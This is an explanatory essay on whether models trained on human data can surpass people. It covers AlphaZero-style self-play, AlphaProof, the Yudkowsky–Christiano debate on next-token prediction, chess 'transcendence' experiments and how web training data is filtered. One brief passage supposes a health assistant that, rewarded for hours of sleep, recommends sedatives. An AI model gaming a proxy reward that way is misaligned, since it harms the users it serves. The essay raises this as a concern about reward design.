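Learning from people first need not impose a permanent limit. AlphaGo started with human games and still beat Lee. A later version, AlphaGo Master, started the same way and won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, beat Master by 89 games to 11 after a longer training run of 40 days. The human start may therefore have held Master back, although Master also used hand-designed features. Even so, a system that began by imitating humans went well past them once self-play removed the limit of imitation alone.

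AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*, from 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a chess program already far stronger than any person. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Silver and Sutton add that it found fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Human players had not found those strategies despite having centuries of recorded games to learn from, which is evidence that AlphaZero surpassed their pooled knowledge as well as the best individual player.

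### From games to proofs

AlphaProof applied a similar method to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. A Lean proof is either valid or not, much as a game of Go is won or lost, so the system can attempt a problem many times and learn from its successful attempts.

Silver and Sutton treat AlphaProof as a sign that the change they want has begun. AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

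AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into Lean, a formal proof language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

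AlphaProof is weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero that AI can learn without human data. Google DeepMind built it by combining AlphaZero's algorithm with a pretrained language model, and its practice problems came from about a million that people had written in ordinary mathematical language. Its silver-medal result was also not superhuman. AlphaProof does show that a system can learn from far more proofs than people have written, if something can check them. Its successors are more relevant to whether human text limits models to human ability. In 2026, AI systems proved results that no mathematician had proved, although developers had also trained many of those systems on human text.

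Silver and Sutton also cite DeepSeek's use of RLVR for mathematics written in ordinary language. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a language model new abilities or makes it better at using the ones it already had.

### Where the score comes from

Computers can score results in Go and formal mathematics exactly and with little computation, which isn't possible in most subjects. A Go program can determine the winner of a finished game almost instantly. Nobody can score a history essay, a business strategy or advice to a friend about a divorce that quickly and exactly.

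The speed of feedback matters as well as its accuracy. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. An AI teaching assistant that learned from exam results might get one score per student per term. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that trials of a new drug can't be completed overnight, and they suggest that such delays could usefully slow AI's self-improvement. But such slow feedback would also make experience a much less attractive replacement for trillions of tokens of text.

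They also concede that earlier reinforcement-learning systems, such as those that played games, did not move from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. Large language models took over partly because human text covers a huge variety of tasks. They answer that many real-world measurements, such as costs, error rates, profits and health data, could serve as rewards, and that agents can now act in enough real settings to collect them.

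Most of these measurements are only roughly related to what people want. A health assistant rewarded for hours of sleep might recommend sedatives. In Go, by contrast, the reward is for winning, which is exactly what the player is trying to do. Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from users to correct bad rewards over time, but admit that this cannot guarantee perfect alignment. It also makes the system depend on human judgement again. That judgement may be good enough to prevent harm, but a user who can't tell good advice from bad will have trouble correcting the reward.

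Companies are already trying to apply reinforcement learning to work without an exact score. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) notes that research on training agents with synthetic tasks has concentrated on tasks that a program can check, especially coding, while most professional work consists of things like memos and legal chronologies, whose quality depends on judgement. The company built rewards for such tasks, trained an existing open model on them, and reports an average gain of 4.1 points across six benchmarks. These are the vendor's own results, and a modest improvement in office work is far from AlphaZero's superhuman play. But they suggest that reinforcement learning can still help without an exact score, though it is harder.

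Facts are another obstacle to learning without human data. AlphaZero could in principle discover everything about winning at chess alone, because it all follows from the rules, but the boiling point of ethanol does not follow from any rules that a program could practise with. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes an experiment that shows both the promise and the problem of learning without human data. Researchers from Tel Aviv University and Stanford trained two small models together from scratch. One wrote short programs that produced sequences of symbols, and the other learned to predict the next symbol. The first model received feedback on how much its sequences helped the second to learn.

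With more computing power, the second model became better at predicting real text, images, music and DNA, although it had never trained on any of them. It also learned faster when it later trained on real data. The researchers say the method cannot teach facts about the world, so it is probably most useful for preparing models to learn from human text or other real data.

### Ineffable Intelligence

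Silver now has a company built around the idea, the London-based Ineffable Intelligence. It was formed in November 2025, and Silver became a director the following January, according to company records cited by Fortune (2026). According to The Decoder, Silver describes its aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a system with no pretraining and no imitation. They work for Sequoia, which invested in the company, so their account is better evidence of how the company is being promoted than of what it is building.

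If that description is accurate, the plan goes further than AlphaProof, which started from a pretrained language model and 100,000 human proofs. It also goes further than the 2025 essay requires. Silver and Sutton expected a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning, and they counted people's reactions as part of an agent's experience.

In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls this the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company chose Google to supply its computing. By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that beat leading players of the video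 game StarCraft II.

Sutton has started a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. On Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from the world itself. By that argument, AlphaZero is an imperfect guide to what they want to build, because its simulator reproduced the whole game exactly.

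Ineffable does not appear to have announced any technical results so far.

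## The case that predicting human text can exceed its writers

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be far harder than writing it, because the text may contain results that its writer did not have to work out. He therefore rejects an assumption that the argument from the loss relies on, that a model which matched human text perfectly would be no more capable than the people who wrote it.

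Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. To write "8,633 = 89 × 97", the author picks two primes and multiplies them. To predict "89" from "8,633 =", a model has to factor the number. A model that can't factor might give equal probability to all 21 two-digit primes, for a penalty of ln 21, or about 3.04, if the prime is a single token. The penalty would be close to zero for a model that can factor. If the primes have several hundred digits, a laptop can still multiply them instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on today's computers, so predicting the page perfectly would take an ability that no person has.

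Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper records an experiment's outcome, and a news story records the day's events. The writers observed what happened or asked someone who had, while the model has to predict it from the preceding text. People may also spend days on a piece of writing, but the model does only limited computation for each token.

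Even mistakes can take skill to predict. If a pupil always forgets to carry the one, the best prediction of her next answer comes from a model that can add correctly and has also learned her habit. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

These examples show a gap in the argument from the loss. People were able to write every word of the text, but predicting it can require solving problems that its writers never faced. Whoever wrote the page about primes started with the factors, whereas the model sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. A model can therefore still lower its loss by improving past human level, so training still rewards that improvement.

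Language models surpassed people at predicting text years ago. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models on OpenWebText, an open imitation of the dataset OpenAI built for GPT-2. People picked the correct next token less often than even small models such as GPT-2-large, and their probability estimates were also worse.

GPT-2-large was nonetheless much worse than people at most of the things people use language for, so superhuman prediction doesn't guarantee much else. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that a good predictor may still plan badly, and that the models may have outpredicted people partly because they store more general knowledge than a person does.

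### Why a hard task need not produce a strong model

Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit, who both work on AI safety, replied to Yudkowsky. They agreed that next-token prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but objected to drawing conclusions about real models from the difficulty of the task.

Christiano's example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly means breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program trained on this game might win only a third of the time, no better than random play, so you can't judge how good the program is from how hard it is to play perfectly.

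Kulveit makes the same point with lottery numbers. Only a godlike being could predict them, but we learn very little from that about the people who try. He argues that models and brains both have limited computing power and have to use it where it improves their predictions most. Very few web pages list the factors of enormous numbers, so a model would gain little by learning to factor them, even if it could.

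The same reasoning weakens the comparison with an actress. Kulveit divides human mistakes into random and systematic ones. Predicting random slips in detail would be about as hard as predicting the lottery. The easiest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to repeat the faulty process that produced it, and a model that does this is imitating the writer.

Kulveit also objects to Yudkowsky's claim that the model's task is harder than being a human, because brains predict too. Part of what they do is anticipate sensory input, and doing that perfectly would also require understanding everything about the universe that can be understood. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the comparison against people who dismiss AI as a mere next-token predictor. If people are also predictors at that level of description, the label can't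 show that a model is limited or that it will become superhuman.

Yudkowsky replied on the forum LessWrong that he had only meant to rebut the argument that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text. That narrower claim seems right, and Kulveit accepts it. Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* still doubted its relevance because they saw no reason to think that current designs could ever predict so well, given realistic limits on their size and training data.

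Christiano asks whether a model develops its own ways of working things out, which then help it predict people, or does its most useful thinking by predicting what a person would write next. The loss formula doesn't show which is true. He suggests a test in which the model predicts how an unfinished news story will turn out, once directly and once by predicting the written reasoning of a person trying to work it out. If the second method gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought.

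He expected copying to be the more useful method for most economically relevant tasks, long before models could do without it. If so, the quality of human reasoning in the training text matters a great deal in practice, even though the loss doesn't limit models to human level.

A LessWrong commenter describes another objection, from Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models. When a base model generates a long answer, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. For example, when ChatGPT analyses a chess game, it might write that a queen had been captured when it hadn't. Chess books rarely contain that kind of error, so the model continues as if the statement were true, and its later moves make less and less sense.

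Other commenters replied that people also make mistakes while thinking and then correct them, and they disagreed about how well ChatGPT could do this in 2023. Reinforcement learning now gives models practice in continuing their own text, which should reduce the problem. So LeCun's objection applies mainly to models trained only on human text.

That restriction applies to the whole debate. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question academic by 2024, because developers were adding synthetic data, human feedback and other kinds of training. But those methods usually start from a base model, so it still matters how much a model can gain from human text alone.

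Chess offers a clean test of whether a model trained to predict humans can exceed them. In the replies to Yudkowsky, a commenter called titotal imagined a future GPT trained on every human chess game and no computer games. Titotal expected it to model the psychology of a player like Magnus Carlsen brilliantly but still lose badly to Stockfish, which is built only to play well.

Tom Shlomi answered that the order of the text matters. If the records gave the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess when someone started the record with "White wins". Titotal did not rule this out, but thought it would be an extremely inefficient way to achieve superhuman play. A year later, researchers ran a small version of the experiment.

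### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for cases in which a model outperforms every source that produced its training data. They trained small language models on records of human games from the chess site Lichess. Each model had 50 million weights and learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves. It was not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

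The full dataset had about a billion games, played between January and October 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained each model only on games by players rated below 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. A new Lichess account starts at 1,500.

The researchers rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. They had rated those levels themselves, at about 1,550, 1,840 and 2,140 on the Lichess scale. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

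At a temperature of 0.001, which makes the model play its most probable move almost every time, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The model capped at 1,000 was then rated 450 to 500 points above the best players it had learned from. Under the usual rating formula, it should score more than 90% against them. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded its cap. The model capped at 1,500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

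Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move the 1,000-capped model might play. Cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also played Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

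This fits how weak players lose. They often play reasonable moves for a while and then make a terrible one. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder is very common, so a model that always plays the most common move avoids most blunders.

The games are also some evidence against the idea that errors must accumulate when a model continues its own text. The low-temperature games that Zhang and colleagues analysed lasted 38 moves on average, and the model's input included all its own earlier moves.

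### Why the temperature matters

Zhang and colleagues first prove that a model which simply reproduces its sources' frequencies can't beat the best source. Suppose $k$ sources are equally likely to answer any given question. Let $R(f_i)$ be the average score of source $i$, and $R(\hat f)$ the average score of a model that has learned their combined frequencies perfectly. Then

$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

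because an average is never larger than the largest number in it. At a temperature of 1, then, the argument that human text limits a model to human ability is correct in this setting.

At a temperature of 0, the model that matched human writers in the Australia example answers "Canberra" every time, because it always picks the writers' most common answer. This makes it a better source of answers about capitals, though a worse predictor of what people write.

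The main theorem is that a low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if always choosing the most common answer would score better than the best source. The proof uses a slightly different temperature formula from the usual one, but both lead to the most probable answer as the temperature approaches zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition holds in two simple cases. In one, a single source sometimes guesses at random and otherwise answers correctly. Suppose each question has ten possible answers and the source guesses 90% of the time. It then gives the right answer 19% of the time and each wrong answer 9% of the time. The source is usually wrong, but the right answer is still its most common one, so a model that has learned these frequencies scores 100% at a temperature of 0.

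The other case has several specialists, each of whom is always right in one field and guesses at random in the others. With ten specialists, ten equally common fields and ten possible answers to each question, each specialist scores 19% overall and the model scores 100%, the same as in the first case.

Both proofs depend on the guesses being random. If the other nine specialists all gave the same wrong answer, they would outvote the one who knew. The theorem also assumes the model has learned from unlimited data and that the test questions resemble the training ones. In chess, almost every position after about move 15 is new, so the model usually has no record of what past players did there. It has to learn which positions are similar and treat them alike.

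Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1,500-capped model to a lack of diverse errors. They found that players' choices in common positions varied most in the games capped at 1,000 and least in those capped at 1,500. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2,000 who does the same. Better players may share the same gaps in their understanding, which voting can't correct.

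That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The other two models ended up at about the same rating despite their different caps, so perhaps 1,500 is roughly the limit for a network of this size that plays from a bare list of moves. Training a larger network on the same games would help tell the two explanations apart.

The researchers also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion weights on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved their answers. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to chess, but it doesn't show that the models outperformed the people whose text they had learned from. Zhang and colleagues show that a model can remove human errors, but they neither claim nor offer evidence that it can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

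### Independent and shared mistakes in comment threads

Comment threads contain both scattered mistakes and popular misconceptions. Imagine 100 factual questions that people have answered many times online. On 80 of them, 60% of comments are right and the other 40% give the same wrong answer. On the remaining 20, 30% are right and 70% repeat a misconception. The table shows how often a model that learned these proportions exactly would answer correctly at different sampling temperatures.

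| Temperature | On the 80 questions | On the 20 questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as a random comment) | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% | 58% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the proportions and then rescales them to sum to 1. On the 80 questions, squaring gives 0.36 for the right answer and 0.16 for the wrong one, so the chance of being right is 69%. On the 20 questions, it gives 0.09 and 0.49, so the chance is 16%.

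At a temperature of 0, the model scores 80% and beats the typical commenter, who scores 54%. It would still lose to an expert who scores 90%. If that expert had written some of the comments, the model would not count as transcendent, because it would not have beaten its best source.

The improvement also has a drawback. On the 20 difficult questions, a random comment is right 30% of the time, but the model at a temperature of 0 is always wrong. Its mistakes are fewer and more predictable, and they are exactly the ones that most commenters make.

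Now suppose that the 70% who are wrong about the 20 questions split evenly among seven different wrong answers, with 10% giving each. The commenters know no more than before, and a random comment still scores 54%. But because they no longer share the same error, the right answer, at 30%, is now the most common one, so the model gets all 100 questions right at a temperature of 0 and beats the expert.

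A thousand times as many comments of the same kind would give the model a more precise estimate of the 70%, but it would still repeat the shared misconception. Text in which the right answer is more common would help, and so would some clue about which writers to trust.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

A year after the chess paper, an overlapping group of researchers looked for other ways in which a model might outperform its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three:

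- **Skill denoising:** the sources all write about the same things and make different mistakes, which a vote removes.
- **Skill selection:** different sources know different subjects, and the model follows whoever tends to know about the subject at hand.
- **Skill generalization:** no source knows the answer, but the model can work it out by combining what several of them know.

They tested each with invented facts. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o mini replace the people, places and things with fictional names, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs of simple sentences of the form "The employer of A is B". When an expert made a mistake, the wrong answer was still the right type of thing, such as the wrong country where the sentence called for a country. The researchers fine-tuned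 existing models on these paragraphs and had them complete the true facts.

In the denoising test, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2 completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts. As in the comment example with scattered errors, most of what the model read was false, but the false statements differed from one another.

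Denoising therefore lets a model outperform the average writer. It can also make a model more reliable than the best individual writer, as it did with the chess models. It does not take a model beyond the writers' pooled knowledge, because the evidence for each answer is already in the text.

Through selection, a model can exceed each writer's average accuracy even without a low temperature, if people write more about what they know. Imagine a doctor who answers 90% of medical questions and 30% of legal questions correctly, and a lawyer with the reverse scores. Each averages 60% across the two fields. If both write equally often about each field, a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in their text also scores 60%. But if the doctor writes 80% of the medical text and the lawyer 80% of the legal text, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, in each field.

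This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that every source was equally likely to answer every question. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption and prove that, with two experts $a$ and $b$, the model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is expert $a$'s expected score on question $x$, $g(a\mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ wrote the text about it, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over test questions. In words, each expert must tend to write more about the questions they answer better than the other expert does. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in both fields. If both experts wrote equally often about every question, the product would be zero.

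Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert different areas of knowledge. They also varied how strictly experts kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, experts never wrote about clusters in which they knew nothing, while at the loosest they wrote about a fifth of the facts in those clusters and got them all wrong. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Its accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects.

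The web probably meets this condition for some subjects and not others. Most people who write at length about repairing diesel engines have repaired some. But people with no training write a lot about diet and vaccines, so the volume of text on those subjects is a poor guide to who knows the answer.

A developer can also tell the model who produced each label. *REALM* (2026) notes that ordinary imitation treats everyone who labels training data as equally expert. Its method estimates how reliable each annotator is, using only their identities and no ratings of their work. It treats each label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess, and learns the weight of the right answer for each person. If a large group of annotators shared a misconception, though, they would agree with each other and presumably look reliable.

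Selecting which writer to follow on each question lets a model do better than the average writer, and can make it better overall than any of the writers. But selection alone can't make it better than the best writer on a given question. A model that always followed a doctor on medicine would repeat the doctor's mistakes.

### Answers that no single writer knew

By generalizing, a model can answer a question better than the best writer on it in the training text. Suppose one expert knows that Ada works for a company called Corvin, and another knows that Corvin has its head office in Tarrow. Neither can say which town Ada's employer is based in, but someone who had read both could.

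Abreu and colleagues trained a Llama model with one billion weights on single facts from experts who each knew one cluster of facts and made no mistakes. They added 80,000 examples that combined two facts from the same expert, to show the model what combined questions look like. They then tested it on questions that combined facts from different clusters, so no expert knew both.

The model answered 34% of these questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the town that appeared most often as a head office, would have scored 20%. So the model did combine knowledge that no expert had combined, but not very reliably. It could recall the individual facts almost perfectly, so its wrong answers usually came from failing to combine them.

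Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added more examples of combined facts. Rewording the single facts raised it from 34% to 37%, while rewording the combined examples made no difference. But the experts could supply only a limited number of combined examples, because each could combine only facts they already knew.

Letting the model write out the intermediate step, naming Ada's employer and then the employer's location, helped much more and raised its accuracy above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, since some expert knows the answer to each step. A model that reasons in writing can therefore reach conclusions that none of its sources reached, even though each step is one that some source could have taken. Don Swanson's work on fish oil was similar, but he also had to notice which two sets of papers belonged together, whereas the test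 questions told the model what to combine.

Generalization can take a model beyond the best writer on each question, but not beyond the writers' pooled knowledge. Every correct answer in the experiment followed from facts that the experts had already written down. Abreu and colleagues mention a further possibility, "skill discovery", which their framework doesn't cover. Yudkowsky's examples suggest how prediction might lead to it. A model that learned to predict the results of experiments from their descriptions could try to do the same for experiments that nobody had run. How well real models can do this has to be tested, because neither the loss formula nor the experiments on chess and invented facts can show it.

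## How web text is filtered, weighted and rewritten

Developers discard most of the web before training, give extra weight to some kinds of page, and increasingly use a model to rewrite part of what remains. The comment-thread examples left out these steps and had the model learn from everything people post, in the proportions in which they post it. Most of the steps depend on how a text looks or what kind of text it is, and few check whether it is true.

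Two open datasets of web text are unusually well documented. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Hugging Face built FineWeb and its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) does the same for DCLM. Both research groups tested their choices by training models that differed only in their data and comparing their benchmark scores.

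### Extraction, rules and duplicates

A web page is stored as code, so a program has to separate the article from the menus. Common Crawl supplies text already extracted from pages, but it keeps a lot of clutter. In one example from Li and colleagues, a 1990 New York Times list of flea markets comes with login prompts and the newspaper's entire list of sections. Better extraction software halved the average length of a page. It also raised a small model's average score on 22 tasks from 20.7 to 24.1, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

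Simple rules come next, and FineWeb's first set is much like Olmo 3's. The developers of C4, an older dataset, also dropped every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule improved benchmark scores but deleted about 30% of the text, so they looked for cheaper ones. They computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse set of pages and picked out those that differed most. Of 16 candidate rules they kept three, which remove a page if:

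- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together, these three rules removed about 22% of the text and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. A long comment in full sentences would pass all three even if it was wrong, while a thread of one-line jokes could easily break the first and third.

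To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues break each page into overlapping runs of five words and compute 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any group. Let $s$ be the number of runs the two pages share, divided by the number of different runs in the two pages combined. Each fingerprint matches with probability $s$, so the chance of catching the pair is

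$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

This is about 5% when $s$ is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75 and almost 100% when it is 0.9.

Removing more duplicates did not produce better training data for FineWeb. The team first removed duplicates across all 96 releases of Common Crawl, starting with the newest, which deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest releases. Models trained on the result barely improved. The team then took a release from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth that remained and another on deleted text. The model trained on deleted text performed better, and the remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Presumably, good pages stay online for years, so their 2013 copies were deleted as duplicates of newer ones, while much of the junk appeared only once and was kept. The team decided to remove duplicates only within each release, and the final dataset has 15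 trillion tokens.

### How a quality classifier works

Developers train a quality classifier on examples of the text they want.

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They told it to focus on primary- and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise it might have favoured highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3.

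That left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the total. Lowering the threshold on the model's rating scale from 3 to 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, about four times as many, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The team chose 3 as a compromise between performance on knowledge benchmarks and performance on other benchmarks.

The gains were large for a change that added no new text. Two otherwise identical models, with 1.7 billion weights each, were each trained on 350 billion tokens, one model on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the FineWeb model scored 33% and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 46% and 57%, respectively.

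DCLM's classifier is simpler and uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words on a page. It was trained on 200,000 positive examples and 200,000 negative ones, which were random web pages. Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The other half came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

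Li and colleagues took each Reddit question and its highest-scoring answer. They required at least three comments on the question and a score of at least 5 for the top answer, and if answers tied they took the longest. They therefore used Reddit text, chosen by Reddit's voters, as a standard of quality for the rest of the web. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes small models for devices such as phones, also lists Reddit among the sources of positive examples for its classifier.

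Some of the alternative positive examples came from more respectable sources. The table shows how models with 6.9 billion weights scored when the classifier learned from each set of examples and kept the top 10% of pages. The first column of scores is the average on the 22 tasks. Random guessing would score 25 on MMLU because each question has four answer choices.

| Positive examples | 22 tasks | MMLU |
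|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Wikipedia worked less well as a guide for filtering than the mixture of chatbot conversations and Reddit answers. One plausible reason is that the benchmarks and the mixture both consist largely of questions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from Reddit, because the two halves of the mixture were always used together.

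With better training settings, the winning filter raised the average on the 22 tasks from 39.7 to 44.1 and the MMLU score from 25.5 to 38.3. The lower scores came from a model trained on pages that had gone through the rules and the removal of duplicates but not the filter. Its MMLU score was close to what guessing would give. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain DCLM's high scores, because the MMLU score rose slightly when the team deleted text that overlapped with MMLU questions and trained a model again.

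In a comparison using smaller models, the word-pair classifier beat more elaborate ways of choosing pages, including asking a language model whether each page was suitable for training. Selecting pages from the most heavily linked sites, roughly how early search engines judged importance, did worse than choosing pages at random.

### Weighting by topic and format

Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text in training data with sources such as Wikipedia, books and academic papers, which developers used to assume they should add. This helped when the web text had gone through only simple filtering, raising the average score by 2.2 points for C4, but it lowered the average by 1.2 points with DCLM's filtered pages. A source's reputation is therefore a poor guide to how much of it to include in training data.

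Wettig and colleagues looked for better proportions by experiment. As well as the 24 formats described earlier, such as comment sections and academic writing, they sorted pages into 24 topics. For each of these two schemes they then:

1. trained 512 tiny models, with 50 million weights each, on different random mixtures
2. measured how well each model predicted the right answers to benchmark questions
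3. fitted a statistical model that estimates this result for any mixture
4. searched for the mixture with the best estimate, using no category at more than 6.5 times its natural share.

They did this for MMLU, for HellaSwag (a common-sense test in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage), and for both together. The table shows the percentage of text allocated to some of the formats.

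| Format | Natural share | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 19.7 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The best mixture for an academic exam contains slightly more comment threads than the web does, and three times as many question-and-answer forums, which suggests that comment threads aren't especially bad for learning. The mixture for HellaSwag contains less of both than the web does. The right amount of forum text therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to do, though even the mixture with the fewest comment threads keeps more than half of them.

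The exact percentages are not very reliable, because they come from tiny models. Wettig and colleagues warn that the estimates are noisy and may not carry over to larger models. But the mixtures also helped models 20 times larger, with a billion weights. In these models, combining the best topics and formats raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.6%. Using the FineWeb-Edu filter alone gave 54.2%, and combining it with the topic and format mixture gave 56.2%.

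In the same experiments, Wettig and colleagues copied the proportions of topics and formats that each filter produced, but chose pages at random within each topic and format. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35% of DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's filter mostly works by changing the mix of page types, for example by including more encyclopaedic articles and fewer product pages. DCLM's filter depends more on which pages it picks within each type, so it can raise the share of comment sections and still improve the model, presumably by choosing better threads.

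### What a quality score measures

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that pages scored as high "quality" only partly resemble the good examples. They trained models with 350 million weights on the top-scoring pages from several classifiers, with increasingly strict cut-offs. Benchmark scores generally rose as the cut-offs tightened. But for most of the reference collections, the models at first got better at predicting the collection itself, then got worse. With two of the collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the supposedly good text less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

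The reason is in how a classifier ranks pages. Let $p_H(x)$ be how common a kind of page is in the good collection and $p_L(x)$ how common it is on the web. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both, the ideal score is

$$s(x)=\frac{p_H(x)}{p_H(x)+p_L(x)}$$

Suppose news features make up 10% of the good collection and 5% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 1% and 0.1%. The features score 0.67 and the physics problems 0.91. A strict filter would keep the physics problems and discard the features, even though features are ten times as common in the good collection. This happens because a page scores higher for being unlike the ordinary web as well as for being like the good collection.

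Using a reference collection to filter web text seems to work better than training on the collection itself. Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to build a reference collection large enough to train on directly, then used that collection as the standard of quality for filtering the web again. Training on the collection gave 50.1% accuracy, while training on the newly filtered pages gave 53.8%. They conclude that filters are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and that small, excellent collections are generally more useful for training filters than for training models.

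Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a stricter test of quality. A model trained on the cleaner of two datasets should predict the dirtier one better than a model trained on the dirtier one does, because clean text is easier to learn from. They tried the test on datasets they had made dirtier by shuffling the words in some pages. Datasets with fewer shuffled pages mostly passed against datasets with more, but text with no shuffled pages was an exception. Pages chosen by a quality classifier did not pass against lower-scoring pages. They suggest that the classifier's scores reflect something closer to similarity of style or subject.

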